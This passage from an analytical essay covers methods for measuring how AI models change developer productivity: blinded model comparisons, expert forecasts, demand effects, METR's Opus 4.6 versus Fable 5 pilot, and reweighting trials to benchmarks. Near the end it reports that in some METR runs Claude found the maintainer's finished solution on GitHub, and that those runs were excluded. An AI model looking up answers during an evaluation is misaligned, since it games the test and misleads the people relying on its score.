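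Publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data provides similar protection and lets readers see later changes. For their subgroup comparisons, Becker and colleagues chose familiarity cutoffs that would make the groups roughly equal in size, which is a safe rule because it doesn't depend on the result. Such rules are meant to prevent what happened in the later reanalysis of METR's second trial, where the analyst chose a threshold partly because it produced a larger difference.

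When a trial compares two AI models, researchers can hide which one a participant has. In a comparison of Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, both models could appear in the same interface under a neutral name. Participants would know they had AI but not whether they had the newer model, so any excitement about the newer model would affect both groups equally. The blinding may fail if one model is noticeably faster or reveals its name when asked. Asking participants at the end which model they think they used would show how well the blinding worked.

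Hiding the model's name has a drawback, because people adapt to a model they know. A researcher may hand a whole experiment to a model they trust but check every line from an older one. Blinding removes this part of the newer model's advantage, so a blinded trial is better for comparing the models themselves than for predicting how an upgrade would affect a laboratory.

### Predictions collected before the result

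Once people know a result, they tend to think they expected it. METR guarded against this by asking 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the outcome while the trial was still running and METR didn't yet know the result. The economists were mostly academics and PhD students, and the machine learning experts came from leading AI companies and universities. Both groups received a description of the design, the software projects and the developers' experience with AI. On average, the economists predicted a time saving of 39% and the machine learning experts predicted 38%.

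METR paid the experts for accuracy. They predicted the time without AI divided by the time with it, and could earn

$$\max\left(0,\ \$50\times\left(1-(\text{true answer}-\text{guess})^2\right)\right)$$

About a third of the experts could earn up to $100 instead. The correct answer was 1/1.19, or 0.84, because tasks took 19% more time with AI. An expert who expected 39% less time would have guessed about 1.64 and earned $18, while one who expected no effect would have guessed 1 and earned $49.

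Becker and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the formula. Payments can't fall below zero, so an expert whose guess is off by 1 loses nothing more by being further off. Someone who sees a 60% chance that the answer is 1 and a 40% chance that it is 3 has an average expectation of 1.8, but would earn about $11 on average by guessing 1.8 and $30 by guessing 1. METR chose the formula for its simplicity. The flaw probably matters little here, because both groups' predictions were so far from the result.

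METR also told the experts that 25% of the developers had experience with Cursor, a preliminary figure; the final one was 44%. This can't easily explain the experts' optimism, since less experienced users should benefit less from the tool.

The predictions show that METR's result surprised specialists. They also indicate which way researchers and readers are likely to be biased, which helps in judging how closely people have checked a result. METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown it found because the result was so surprising. A 38% time saving would have matched expectations and might have received much less scrutiny, even though the same design flaws could have produced it. Researchers should therefore choose their checks before they see the result.

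### Measuring the influence of participants' guesses

Economists use the term *demand effect* for a change in participants' behaviour caused by their guesses about a study's aim. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) proposes a way to estimate an upper limit on how much of a result such effects could explain. The paper points out that random assignment doesn't remove the problem, because the treatment itself can change what participants think the researchers want. In a trial of AI assistance, a developer may read "AI allowed" as a request to work fast and "AI disallowed" as a sign that slow work is expected.

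The method tells participants what to do and measures how far they comply. In its weak form, the researchers tell some participants that they expect them to do more than they normally would, and tell others that they expect less. In the strong form, they tell participants that they will "do us a favor" by doing more or less. If these messages move people at least as much as their own guesses about what the researchers want, their normal behaviour must lie between the two responses.

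For a trial that measures time, the researchers would ask for fast work on some tasks and slow work on others, in both conditions. Writing $T$ for the average time in each group, the limits are

$$\frac{T_{\text{AI, fast}}}{T_{\text{no AI, slow}}}\ \le\ \text{time ratio}\ \le\ \frac{T_{\text{AI, slow}}}{T_{\text{no AI, fast}}}$$

Suppose that AI-allowed tasks average 76 minutes when the researchers ask for fast work and 84 when they ask for slow work, and that AI-disallowed tasks average 96 and 104. Without any demand effect, meaning any change in pace to please the researchers, the ratio of AI-allowed to AI-disallowed time lies between 76/104 = 0.73 and 84/96 = 0.88. Demand effects alone can't explain the saving, because even the upper limit is below 1. These limits leave out chance error, which widens the range.

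de Quidt and colleagues tried the method on about 19,000 people in seven online experiments, with 11 standard tasks such as sharing money with a stranger. On average, the two weak messages produced behaviour only 0.13 standard deviations apart, while the two strong ones produced a gap of 0.6. The method would fail if many people did the opposite of what the researchers asked. In an experiment that tested each person with and without a strong message, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change and only 5% did the opposite.

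In one task, which was closer to ordinary work, participants pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, and some earned a cent for every 100 points. The effect of this pay on effort was between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations with the weak messages, and between 0.23 and 1.21 with the strong ones. Even the lowest estimate is above zero, so participants' willingness to oblige the researchers couldn't have produced the whole effect. The strong messages changed effort about 3.5 times as much when people weren't paid for their score as when they were. Rewarding speed may therefore make participants less inclined to follow the researchers' wishes, although the weak messages showed no such pattern.

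These figures suggest roughly how much demand effects could change METR's result. If the standard deviation of log time is 0.7, as in the earlier examples, a gap of 0.13 standard deviations in each condition would put the time ratio between about 1.09 and 1.30, still a slowdown. A gap of 0.6 would put it between 0.78 and 1.81, a range that includes a sizeable saving. The weak messages are probably the better guide, since de Quidt and colleagues think these messages already reveal more than participants in a typical study can guess. But professional programming is very different from a ten-minute online task, and in a task-level trial everyone can see which two conditions the researchers are comparing.

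Applying the method to experts would be expensive. A trial would need about 930 tasks with each message to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.13 standard deviations within one condition, whereas METR's first trial had 246 tasks in total. About 45 tasks with each message would be enough to detect a gap of 0.6. Researchers could therefore test weak messages in a large online trial with short programming tasks, and test strong messages in a few tasks added to the end of a trial with experts, where the messages would not affect the main result.

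A simpler option is to give participants in both conditions the same message, so that their guesses about what the researchers want are more alike. In the key-pressing experiment, estimates that used this approach were within 10% of the ordinary estimate. A trial of AI assistance could tell all participants that the researchers want them to work at their normal pace on every task, and that finding a slowdown would be as useful as finding a speed-up.

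A trial may be more realistic if participants feel some pressure to please the experimenter. De Quidt and colleagues note that an experimenter can stand in for a real authority, such as an employer, whose wishes also affect how people work. If a company's managers urge everyone to use AI, its engineers may overuse it, as some of METR's developers did, and a trial without this pressure would then overstate what the company gains from the tool.

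## What can a trial compare when experts will not work without AI?

In February 2026, METR announced that it didn't trust its second trial and listed six other ways to study how AI affects developers' productivity. Three of them still require somebody to work without AI.

| Design on METR's list | What it would improve | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay | Fewer people refuse or drop out | Developers can postpone tasks until the trial is over |
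| A fixed task, done with or without AI | Nobody can hold tasks back | Some people still have to work without AI, and the task may be unusual |
| Randomizing developers instead of tasks | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More refusals and less precision |
| Observing ordinary work | Nobody gives up AI | Chance no longer decides who uses AI |
| Questionnaires | They reach people who refuse trials | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
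| Tests of AI agents working alone | No participants are needed | They don't measure what people do with AI |

Higher pay is the most direct remedy. Suppose AI could do a task in a tenth of the time it takes by hand. In the earlier model of a developer's choices, someone who values a free hour at $120 will finish the task by hand if the trial pays at least $108 an hour, while someone who values it at $300 needs $270. At $270 an hour, 480 hours of work, about as much as in METR's first trial, would cost $130,000, against $24,000 at $50 an hour. A large funder could afford that, though the model does not include how much some developers dislike working without AI.

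A shorter trial makes working without AI easier to bear, since a week without it is a smaller sacrifice than several months of working half with it and half without. But a shorter trial also makes tasks easier to postpone. A developer who wants to save a 20-hour job for an agent only has to wait until the following Monday. Researchers could check for this by asking developers to list everything they plan to do in the next month, then comparing the list with what they did during the trial and after it.

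### One script, two models

METR's pilot of November 2026 compared two AI models on a fixed task, so no participant had to work without AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which trains an existing AI model further on new data. Making such a script faster is ordinary work for an engineer at an AI company.

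METR found that people with Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to match the other group's performance after eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up (8/4.4). It published the result as a research note, a format it describes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its full research posts.

The task suits this kind of trial well because a computer can measure how long the script takes to run, and participants can keep improving it instead of stopping when a test passes. A participant may be disappointed to get the older model, but that is a much smaller loss than having no AI at all.

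A trial that uses one script still measures the speed-up on only one task. If Fable 5's advantage varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, a speed-up of 1.8 on a randomly chosen task would be consistent with an average speed-up across tasks of anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.7, however many people took part. Fine-tuning scripts may also suit the newer model unusually well or unusually badly.

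A trial like this benefits from a third condition in which each model works on the script by itself. If Fable 5 could match the eight-hour result after ten minutes of instructions, most of the 4.4 hours would have added little, and the 1.8 figure would mainly reflect how long people choose to stay involved.

### Time to reach the same score

METR's speed-up answers the question of how soon people with the newer model match what people with the older one achieve in a given time. If $S_{\text{old}}(h)$ and $S_{\text{new}}(h)$ are the two groups' scores after $h$ hours, the researchers find the time $t$ at which

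$$S_{\text{new}}(t) = S_{\text{old}}(8), \qquad \text{speed-up} = \frac{8}{t}$$

How far a gain in score differs from a speed-up depends on how quickly progress slows down. Suppose scores grow as $10\ln(1+h)$ with the older model and $13\ln(1+h)$ with the newer one, so that each hour adds less than the one before. After eight hours the scores are 22.0 and 28.6, which puts the newer model's users 30% ahead. They reached 22.0 after 4.4 hours, so the same data also show a 1.8-fold speed-up. Both figures are correct, although the speed-up sounds larger.

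On these curves the newer model is 30% ahead at every moment, yet the speed-up grows with the time allowed:

| Hours with the older model | Score | Hours the newer model needs to match it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 22.0 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 37.1 | 16.4 | 2.4 |

With a differently shaped curve, the same 30% lead corresponds to a different speed-up. If scores rise by the same amount every hour, the speed-up is 1.3-fold. If both groups make nearly all their progress in the first few hours, the newer model's users could match the others' eight-hour score in an hour and a half, which is a more than fivefold speed-up. Readers need to see the whole curve because they can't tell from the 1.8 alone what would happen in a trial of two hours or two weeks.

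The time measure does have one clear advantage over the percentage, which is that it doesn't depend on the units of the score. Imagine a script that originally takes 100 minutes, and that the older model's users get down to 20 and the newer model's users to 10. The first group has removed 80% of the running time and the second 90%, which sounds like a small difference. But the scripts now run five and ten times as fast as the original, which sounds like a large one. The moment at which the second group's script first took 20 minutes is the same either way. (With several participants per group, this is exactly true of the median script. Averages can cross at slightly different times in different units.)

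Using the newer group's final score, 28.6, as the target would give a different speed-up. On the logarithmic curves, people with the older model would need 16.4 hours to reach that score, a speed-up of 2.05. Researchers would have to extrapolate to get this figure from an eight-hour trial. METR's choice of target avoids this.

When progress is slow, small errors in the scores also become larger errors in the time estimates. If chance moved the older group's score in the example by one point, or about 5%, the speed-up would change to 1.6 or 2.0. Participants who know they have eight hours may also spend the first three on an ambitious rewrite that raises their score only later. If METR had given the Fable 5 group only 4.4 hours, the group might have scored higher by then than it did 4.4 hours into the eight.

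### What two models can't show

The newer model's gain over no AI is a product of two speed-ups:

$$\frac{T_{\text{no AI}}}{T_{\text{new}}} = \frac{T_{\text{no AI}}}{T_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{T_{\text{old}}}{T_{\text{new}}}$$

The pilot measures only the speedup from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, which is 1.8-fold. If Opus 4.6 halves the time people need without AI, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast as they would be unaided. If Opus 4.6 instead slows them as much as early-2025 tools slowed the developers in METR's study, Fable 5 makes them only 1.5 times as fast.

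Researchers can estimate a new model's speedup over no AI by taking the speedup from an older trial of AI against no AI and multiplying it by the speedup of each later model over the one before. This estimate is valid only if all the comparisons describe the same tasks. For example, a bug might take 60 minutes by hand, 30 with model A and 30 with model B, while a prototype takes 600 minutes by hand, 600 with A and 200 with B. A trial of A against no AI that uses the bug would measure a twofold speedup, and a later trial of B against A that uses the prototype would measure a threefold speedup. Multiplying them gives a sixfold speedup, although B makes people only twice as fast as working by hand on the bug and three times as fast on the prototype.

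This mistake is easy to make because people change their tasks as the tools improve. METR expects the measured gain to be larger on the tasks people do after they get AI than on the tasks they did before. If so, a chain of trials, each using the typical tasks of its time, would tend to overstate the gain on the original work.

The comparisons also have to use the same target score. In the example with logarithmic curves, a third model might raise users' scores by another 30%, to $16.9\ln(1+h)$. Users of the second and third models would each reach the previous model's eight-hour score 1.8 times as fast, and multiplying the two speedups gives 3.3. Comparing the third model directly with the first gives 3.0, because its users need 2.7 hours to reach the first model's eight-hour score of 22.0. The gap is modest after two steps but grows with each further step.

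Both trials must also use the same version of the shared model with the same tools, and their participants must be similarly skilled at using it. Even then, chance errors accumulate as comparisons are multiplied together. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.15 on the log scale, it is uncertain by a factor of 1.3 in either direction, and the product of five is uncertain by a factor of 1.9.

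One proposal is to estimate the missing factor. A post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, suggests a fixed list of tasks with an estimate of how long each would take a person without AI. Its example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, estimated at 80 hours of work for an engineer in 2022. Researchers would then time people doing the tasks with the latest AI. The post estimates that 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost around $10,000 for every new model, and perhaps ten times as much for experts in a valuable field such as AI research.

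The 80 hours is the weak point, because it is only an estimate. If people take four hours with one model and two with the next, the estimate implies gains over no AI of 20-fold and 40-fold. If the interpreter would really have taken 40 hours without AI, the gains are tenfold and 20-fold. In both cases people work twice as fast with the second model as with the first, since the estimate cancels out. Such a list of tasks would therefore be quite good for tracking progress from model to model, but poor for measuring the total gain unless somebody completes at least some of the tasks without AI.

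### Merali's 13 models

Randomizing people to different models has a precedent. In 2024 the economist Ali Merali recruited 300 professional translators through the freelance platforms Freelancer and Fiverr and randomly assigned each to one of 13 language models or to no AI. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports that tasks took about ten minutes without AI and 31% less time with it, averaged over all the models.

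Splitting 300 people into 14 groups leaves only about 21 in each, too few to compare one model with another. Merali instead fitted a single line across all the models, relating the time participants took to the computing power used to train the model. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 12.3% less time. This method uses every participant to estimate one trend, but it works only if progress follows a reasonably smooth line. METR's pilot doesn't rely on that assumption, but it covers only two models.

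The trend differed a lot between faster and slower translators. Merali timed each translator on a first task without AI and used the times to divide them into a faster and a slower half. The same tenfold increase saved the faster half 4.9% of their time and the slower half 21.1%. The result of comparing two models therefore depends on who takes part, and a trial of average professionals could greatly overstate how much a better model helps the best ones.

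Merali (2025) repeated the experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers in a second paper whose main title is also *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. The paper finds that using a model released a year later reduced the time per task by about 8%. The tasks took 26 minutes on average, and participants used the models in a plain chat window with few tools.

On written and analytical tasks, expert graders rated the quality of work by people without AI at 3.5 out of 7 on average. The best models working alone scored more than 6, and each tenfold increase in training compute added about half a point to a model's score. Yet people using AI scored about 4.3 whichever model they had, so they improved the weaker models' answers and made the best models' answers worse. If METR's participants did something similar with their scripts, a trial of people would miss much of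 the difference between two models. This is another reason to also run each model alone.

Merali also multiplies results in the way described above. Participants with AI earned 81% more per minute than those without, before bonuses, which Merali treats as 1.81 times the productivity. Extending the trend of 8% a year for five years gives

$$\frac{1.813}{0.92^5} \approx 2.75$$

or a gain of 175% over working without AI. This requires the trend to continue well beyond the models in the experiment and to hold for other work. The experiment itself gives some reason for doubt, because the yearly saving was 10.7% on analytical tasks but 4.8%, and not distinguishable from zero, on tasks that involved several steps with other software. Over five years, the first rate multiplies speed by 1.76 and the second by 1.28.

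The 8% and the 1.81 may also count some of the same effect. When measuring the trend, Merali gave participants without AI a release date of zero months, the same as a model from November 2022. If the regression includes those participants, part of the 8% comes from having AI at all, which the 1.81 already includes.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Observational evidence is more convincing when developers do not choose which model they use. This happened on 12 June 2026, when a US export control directive cut off all access to Fable 5, three days after its release. Access returned on 1 July. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, but never Fable 5.

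Hua found that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Most of the developers had switched to Opus 4.8 during the suspension, so the comparison is again between two models.

The design resembles a trial in which access is the treatment. Of these developers' pull requests, 82% named Fable 5 before the suspension, 0.9% during it, and 27% after the model returned. Access therefore changed which model they used on about 54% of pull requests, which is the average of the shares before and after the suspension minus the share during it. Dividing the 1.4-point effect of access by 0.54 gives a 2.6-point effect of use, close to Hua's estimate of 2.7.

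The paper's title overstates its evidence, though. Developers were already getting 93% of their pull requests merged before Fable 5 appeared, so the merge rate could hardly improve. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers had merged 95% themselves. A merge therefore mostly shows that the developer considered the work finished, and finishing it in half the time would not change that result. Hua acknowledges both problems and accepts that measuring time saved would require a randomized trial.

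The number of pull requests is more informative. The Fable 5 users opened 5.0 a day during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, so losing the model didn't visibly reduce their output. Hua considers the comparison group unreliable for this count. Across six other model upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more, but the developers chose whether to switch. These results are compatible with METR's 1.8, because Opus 4.8 is newer than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot, and developers who work faster may make each change larger or stop work earlier. They do suggest that a large speed-up on one demanding task need not increase the amount of work people publish.

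### METR's assessment at Anthropic

Nobody has published a randomized trial of how AI affects the whole research process at a leading AI company, and it is hard to imagine such a company barring half its researchers from using AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic, carried out between August and October 2026, tried to determine this effect without a trial. According to Lorica, a small team reviewed internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on staffing and the computing power used for training, and staff surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

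METR compared the rate at which Anthropic's models were improving with their earlier rate and found that it had about doubled. It then asked what besides AI assistance could explain the change, and was confident that faster growth in training computing power could not explain it. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

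If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or 0.8, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or 1.7. By the same arithmetic, METR's full range for the acceleration, 1.1 to 2.9, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.1 for AI's contribution. Including other companies' models lowers the acceleration to 1.4 and AI's contribution to 1.3.

The range doesn't include uncertainty about the 80%, which is the least certain of the numbers. METR had no comparison condition, so it had to judge what would have happened without AI from interviews and by ruling out other explanations. Better ideas, more experienced staff or a change in what the company chose to optimise could all speed up progress in the same months. And if Anthropic's researchers already used AI during the earlier period, the doubling leaves out the help they got then, just as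 METR's pilot leaves out what Opus 4.6 contributes.

The 1.7 figure above can be roughly checked against Kwa's estimate that coding agents make an Anthropic researcher about 2.8 times as productive, or twice as productive after allowing for wordier code. If progress grows as labour to the power 0.55, these gains would make it 1.8 or 1.5 times as fast. The agreement is only weak supporting evidence, since both estimates have wide ranges and Kwa's comparison period is 2021–2024.

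Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information on most of the key evidence. According to METR, the company wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

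Those terms are better than nothing, but they don't replace the data. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Another team with the same documents might well have reached a different number. METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, which may be the ones where AI helps most.

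The assessment still drew on far more information than METR usually has when it evaluates a model before release. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 using access to the model and some information from Anthropic, and refers readers to the assessment for a broader view based on "much more internal information."

When Anthropic next has a new internal model, it could produce stronger evidence with little extra effort by giving the model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a month before the rest. Nobody would have to work without AI. Because the teams would be chosen at random, METR would not have to guess what the teams without the new model would have done with it. However, the trial would measure only the effect of moving from one model to the next, and teams that share code would influence one another.

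## How can a trial be matched to the tasks in a benchmark?

In March 2025, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working without human help, could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person an hour. In METR's trial that spring, developers mostly used this model and its predecessor, and their tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

Both results can be right. The estimate comes from a *benchmark*, a set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. It describes a model working alone, with its success checked automatically. The trial timed people who knew their projects well, could use AI as they liked, and had to satisfy other maintainers. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, a conference for people who build AI software, METR's Joel Becker also distinguishes what a model completes on its own from what happens when a developer works with it.

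METR calls its benchmark measure a *time horizon*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve for each agent, which relates its chance of success to that time:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

Here $t$ is the time the expert takes, $h$ is the time horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time), and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is one hour and $b$ is set to 1 for simplicity, the agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks.

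The curve doesn't show how long a person would take with the agent's help. Researchers can connect trial and benchmark results by running agents on the trial's tasks, giving experts the benchmark's tasks with and without AI, or recalculating the trial's result for the benchmark's mix of tasks.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known coding benchmark, consists of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. An agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. Its solution counts as correct if it passes the tests written by the person who originally fixed the issue.

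METR (2026) checked whether people who run such projects would accept these solutions. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 solutions written by five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, for 95 of the issues. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI by 0.68, so a model whose solutions the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Across all attempts, including those that failed the tests, the adjusted merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark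 score (standard error 2.7 points).

The adjustment is reasonable if maintainers reject good work by people and by AI equally often. But the 68% acceptance rate comes from only 47 fixes and could easily have been 55% or 81%, which would have made the adjusted score 62% or 42% instead of 50%. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. Without the adjustment, the gap between merge rate and benchmark score is 35 points, so adjusting changes the size of the gap but not its direction.

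The maintainers rejected some solutions because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others only because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 4 Opus had barely more solutions accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of its failures were only about code quality. A developer would notice that improvement immediately, since a working solution with poor code quality takes much less time to fix than one that doesn't work.

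METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a change after review. But the comparison favored the agents in one respect, since the maintainers ignored missing tests.

The models are also old, and the study is little help in predicting how newer ones would do. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but this estimate is uncertain (standard error 5.5). When the analysis includes only models that led the field at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a trend.

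Memorised answers are another problem with this benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called it increasingly contaminated, meaning that the issues or their solutions were in models' training data, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Maintainer review can't correct for contamination, because a memorised fix would pass review as well as the tests.

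### Agents on the trial's own tasks

The maintainers in the merge study reviewed benchmark tasks, which may differ from the tasks in METR's trial. METR's *Research Update* (2025) removes this difference by running an agent on 18 issues from the trial, 15 from stdlib, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Those projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours.

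The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with basic tools for reading, editing and running code. It passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts, with an interval of 19 percentage points either way. METR's staff reviewed one attempt on each of 15 issues by hand. None was ready to merge, although four passed all the tests. Of those four, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting rules.

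The 38% is close to what the benchmark would predict. With a one-hour horizon and $b=1$, the curve above gives 43% for a 1.3-hour task. So the trial's tasks were probably not much harder for the agent than benchmark tasks of the same length, at least when success is judged by the tests. This makes unusually difficult tasks a less likely explanation for the slowdown in the trial. The stricter standard for success and the role of the human could still explain it.

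None of the four solutions that passed the tests was mergeable, compared with roughly one in two in the later merge study, but chance could explain the difference. If half of such solutions were acceptable, four in a row would still be rejected one time in 16. The standards also differed, since METR's staff counted missing tests against the agent. The changes were larger too, with human fixes of more than 500 lines here, compared with an average of about 17 in the merge study.

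METR picked issues for which the maintainers had written tests, starting with the shortest. These issues may be more clearly defined than the rest of the trial's work. If so, the agent would have done worse on a random sample. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and strict rules about documentation and style. For a small internal tool, an agent's code might be good enough without changes.

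Anyone who repeats this comparison has to keep the answers away from the agent. In several runs, Claude found the maintainer's finished solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs. Blocking internet access solves only part of the problem, because newer models may have been trained on solutions published in 2025. Researchers who want to match a trial of open-source work to a benchmark should therefore run the agents during the trial or use models trained before it began.

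### From a success rate to a time ratio

A success rate and a time ratio are different quantities, but a simple model connects them. Suppose a developer always gives the task to an agent first. Writing the instructions and checking the result takes a fraction $c$ of the time that the whole task would take by hand. With probability $p$ the result is usable, and otherwise the developer throws it away and starts again by hand. Then

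$$\text{time ratio} = c + (1-p)$$

AI saves time only if $p$, the chance of a usable result, is larger than $c$, the time spent instructing and checking as a fraction of the manual time. If $c$ is a fifth, the ratio of AI-assisted to manual time is 0.82 (an 18% saving) when 38% of the agent's results are usable and 1.20 (a 20% slowdown) when none are. On METR's 18 issues, the same agent could produce either prediction: the saving if "usable" means passing the tests, and the slowdown if it means ready to merge.

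The closeness of the 1.20 to the trial's 1.19 shouldn't persuade anyone. Other equally plausible values of $c$ would have given 1.10 or 1.40, and real developers don't throw away a solution that needs only documentation.

METR also estimated how long a person would need to make the agent's solutions mergeable. The average was 42 minutes for all 15, and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. The maintainers had taken about 78 minutes per issue by hand. If instructing the agent and checking its work adds a fifth of that time, or 16 minutes, an average issue takes 58 minutes with the agent, or 0.74 times as long as by hand.

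So the repair times predict a large saving, although METR presents the results as helping to explain the slowdown. If a 78-minute issue took 19% longer, or 93 minutes, and repairs took 42 minutes, the developer would have had to spend the other 51 on instructions, waiting and checking. In the trial's screen recordings, waiting for AI and reviewing or cleaning up its output took only 13% of the time, or about 12 of the 93 minutes.

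The repair estimates are probably too low. METR calls them very rough, and its staff could see the maintainer's finished solution when they made them, whereas a developer first has to find out what is wrong. Developers in the trial may also have rarely given the AI whole issues to solve. Timing maintainers while they finish an agent's attempts would be a better test, and the merge study proposes something similar as future work.

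A person can also help an agent partway through a task it would otherwise fail. Fortune (2026) reports that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Suppose 40 of 100 such tasks succeed and 22 of those needed a hint. A benchmark that allows no hints would record a success rate of 18%, even if each hint took the researcher only five minutes.

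### Experts on the benchmark's tasks

The most direct way to match a trial to a benchmark is to have experts do the benchmark's tasks, with and without AI. The task, its specification and the standard for success are then the same for the agent alone, the expert alone and the expert with AI.

Each expert can do a given task only once, so different experts have to do it with and without AI. For example, 12 experts could each do the same 20 tasks, with AI on a random ten, arranged so that six experts have AI on each task. Every task and every expert then appears equally often in both conditions, so a long task or a slow expert doesn't favor either condition.

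Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, came close to this design. They built a web page on which 243 programmers worked with help from seven language models, through autocomplete or a chat window. In both autocomplete and chat, models with better scores on ordinary coding benchmarks made the programmers more productive, but the differences in productivity were not proportional to the differences in score.

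A benchmark may therefore be a fair guide to which of two models helps people more, but a poor guide to the size of the difference. In an extreme case, Merali's consultants and analysts did about equally good work with AI whichever model they had. Both results come from tools that answer questions or complete text, and agents may behave differently.

Some benchmarks, such as METR's, have results for people and for agents on the same tasks. Those results alone can't show how much an agent would help an expert, even if the agent outperformed every expert working without it. An expert with the agent might do better than the agent by itself, or might overrule its good ideas and do worse.

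This approach costs more as tasks get longer. At METR's 2025 rate of $150 an hour, 240 attempts at two-hour tasks cost about $72,000 in pay. The same number of attempts at 16-hour tasks costs $576,000 and takes 3,840 hours, roughly two years of full-time work. AI would shorten some of those attempts, but the half without AI would still take the full time, and experts are least willing to work those hours. Comparing two models, as in METR's fixed-task pilot, avoids asking experts to work without AI, but long tasks would still be expensive.

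### Reweighting a trial

Reweighting needs no new experiment. It asks what the trial's average would have been if its tasks had come in the same proportions as the benchmark's. The researchers sort the tasks into types, estimate the time ratio for each type from the trial, and average those ratios using the benchmark's shares:

$$\text{reweighted ratio} = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the time ratio for tasks of type $k$, and $w_k$ is that type's share of the hours the benchmark would take without AI. This formula extends the earlier one for withheld tasks to any number of types.

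Take a hypothetical trial in which AI slows people down on familiar, loosely specified tasks and speeds them up on unfamiliar, well specified ones:

| Type of task | Time ratio | Share of hours in the trial | Share of hours in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, loosely specified | 1.2 | 80% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar, well specified | 0.6 | 20% | 90% |
| All tasks | | ratio 1.08 | ratio 0.66 |

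With the trial's mix, the average is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.08, an 8% slowdown. With the benchmark's mix, it is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.66, a 34% reduction in time. The tool, the people and the effect on each type of task are the same in both calculations.

As before, each type of task's share should be measured in hours rather than by the number of tasks. If a benchmark has 90 ten-minute tasks and ten eight-hour tasks, the long tasks are 10% of the tasks but take 80 of the 95 hours, or 84%. Benchmark scores usually count every task equally, so a researcher who copies the published proportions will give the short tasks too much weight.

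Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise when the benchmark consists mostly of tasks that are rare in the trial. Suppose the trial in the example has 240 tasks of similar length, 192 familiar and 48 unfamiliar, with the same spread as in earlier examples. The interval for the trial's mix runs from about 0.90 to 1.30. The interval for the benchmark's mix runs from 0.48 to 0.91, which is wider in relative terms because the 48 unfamiliar tasks get 90% of the weight.

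Dividing tasks into more types makes the estimate for each type less certain. If the 240 tasks are divided equally among ten types, each type has 24 tasks, and its time ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 1.75 in either direction. If the benchmark consists mainly of one or two of these types, the reweighted figure will be nearly as uncertain. A study of this size can support at most about two or three types, chosen before the trial.

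### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

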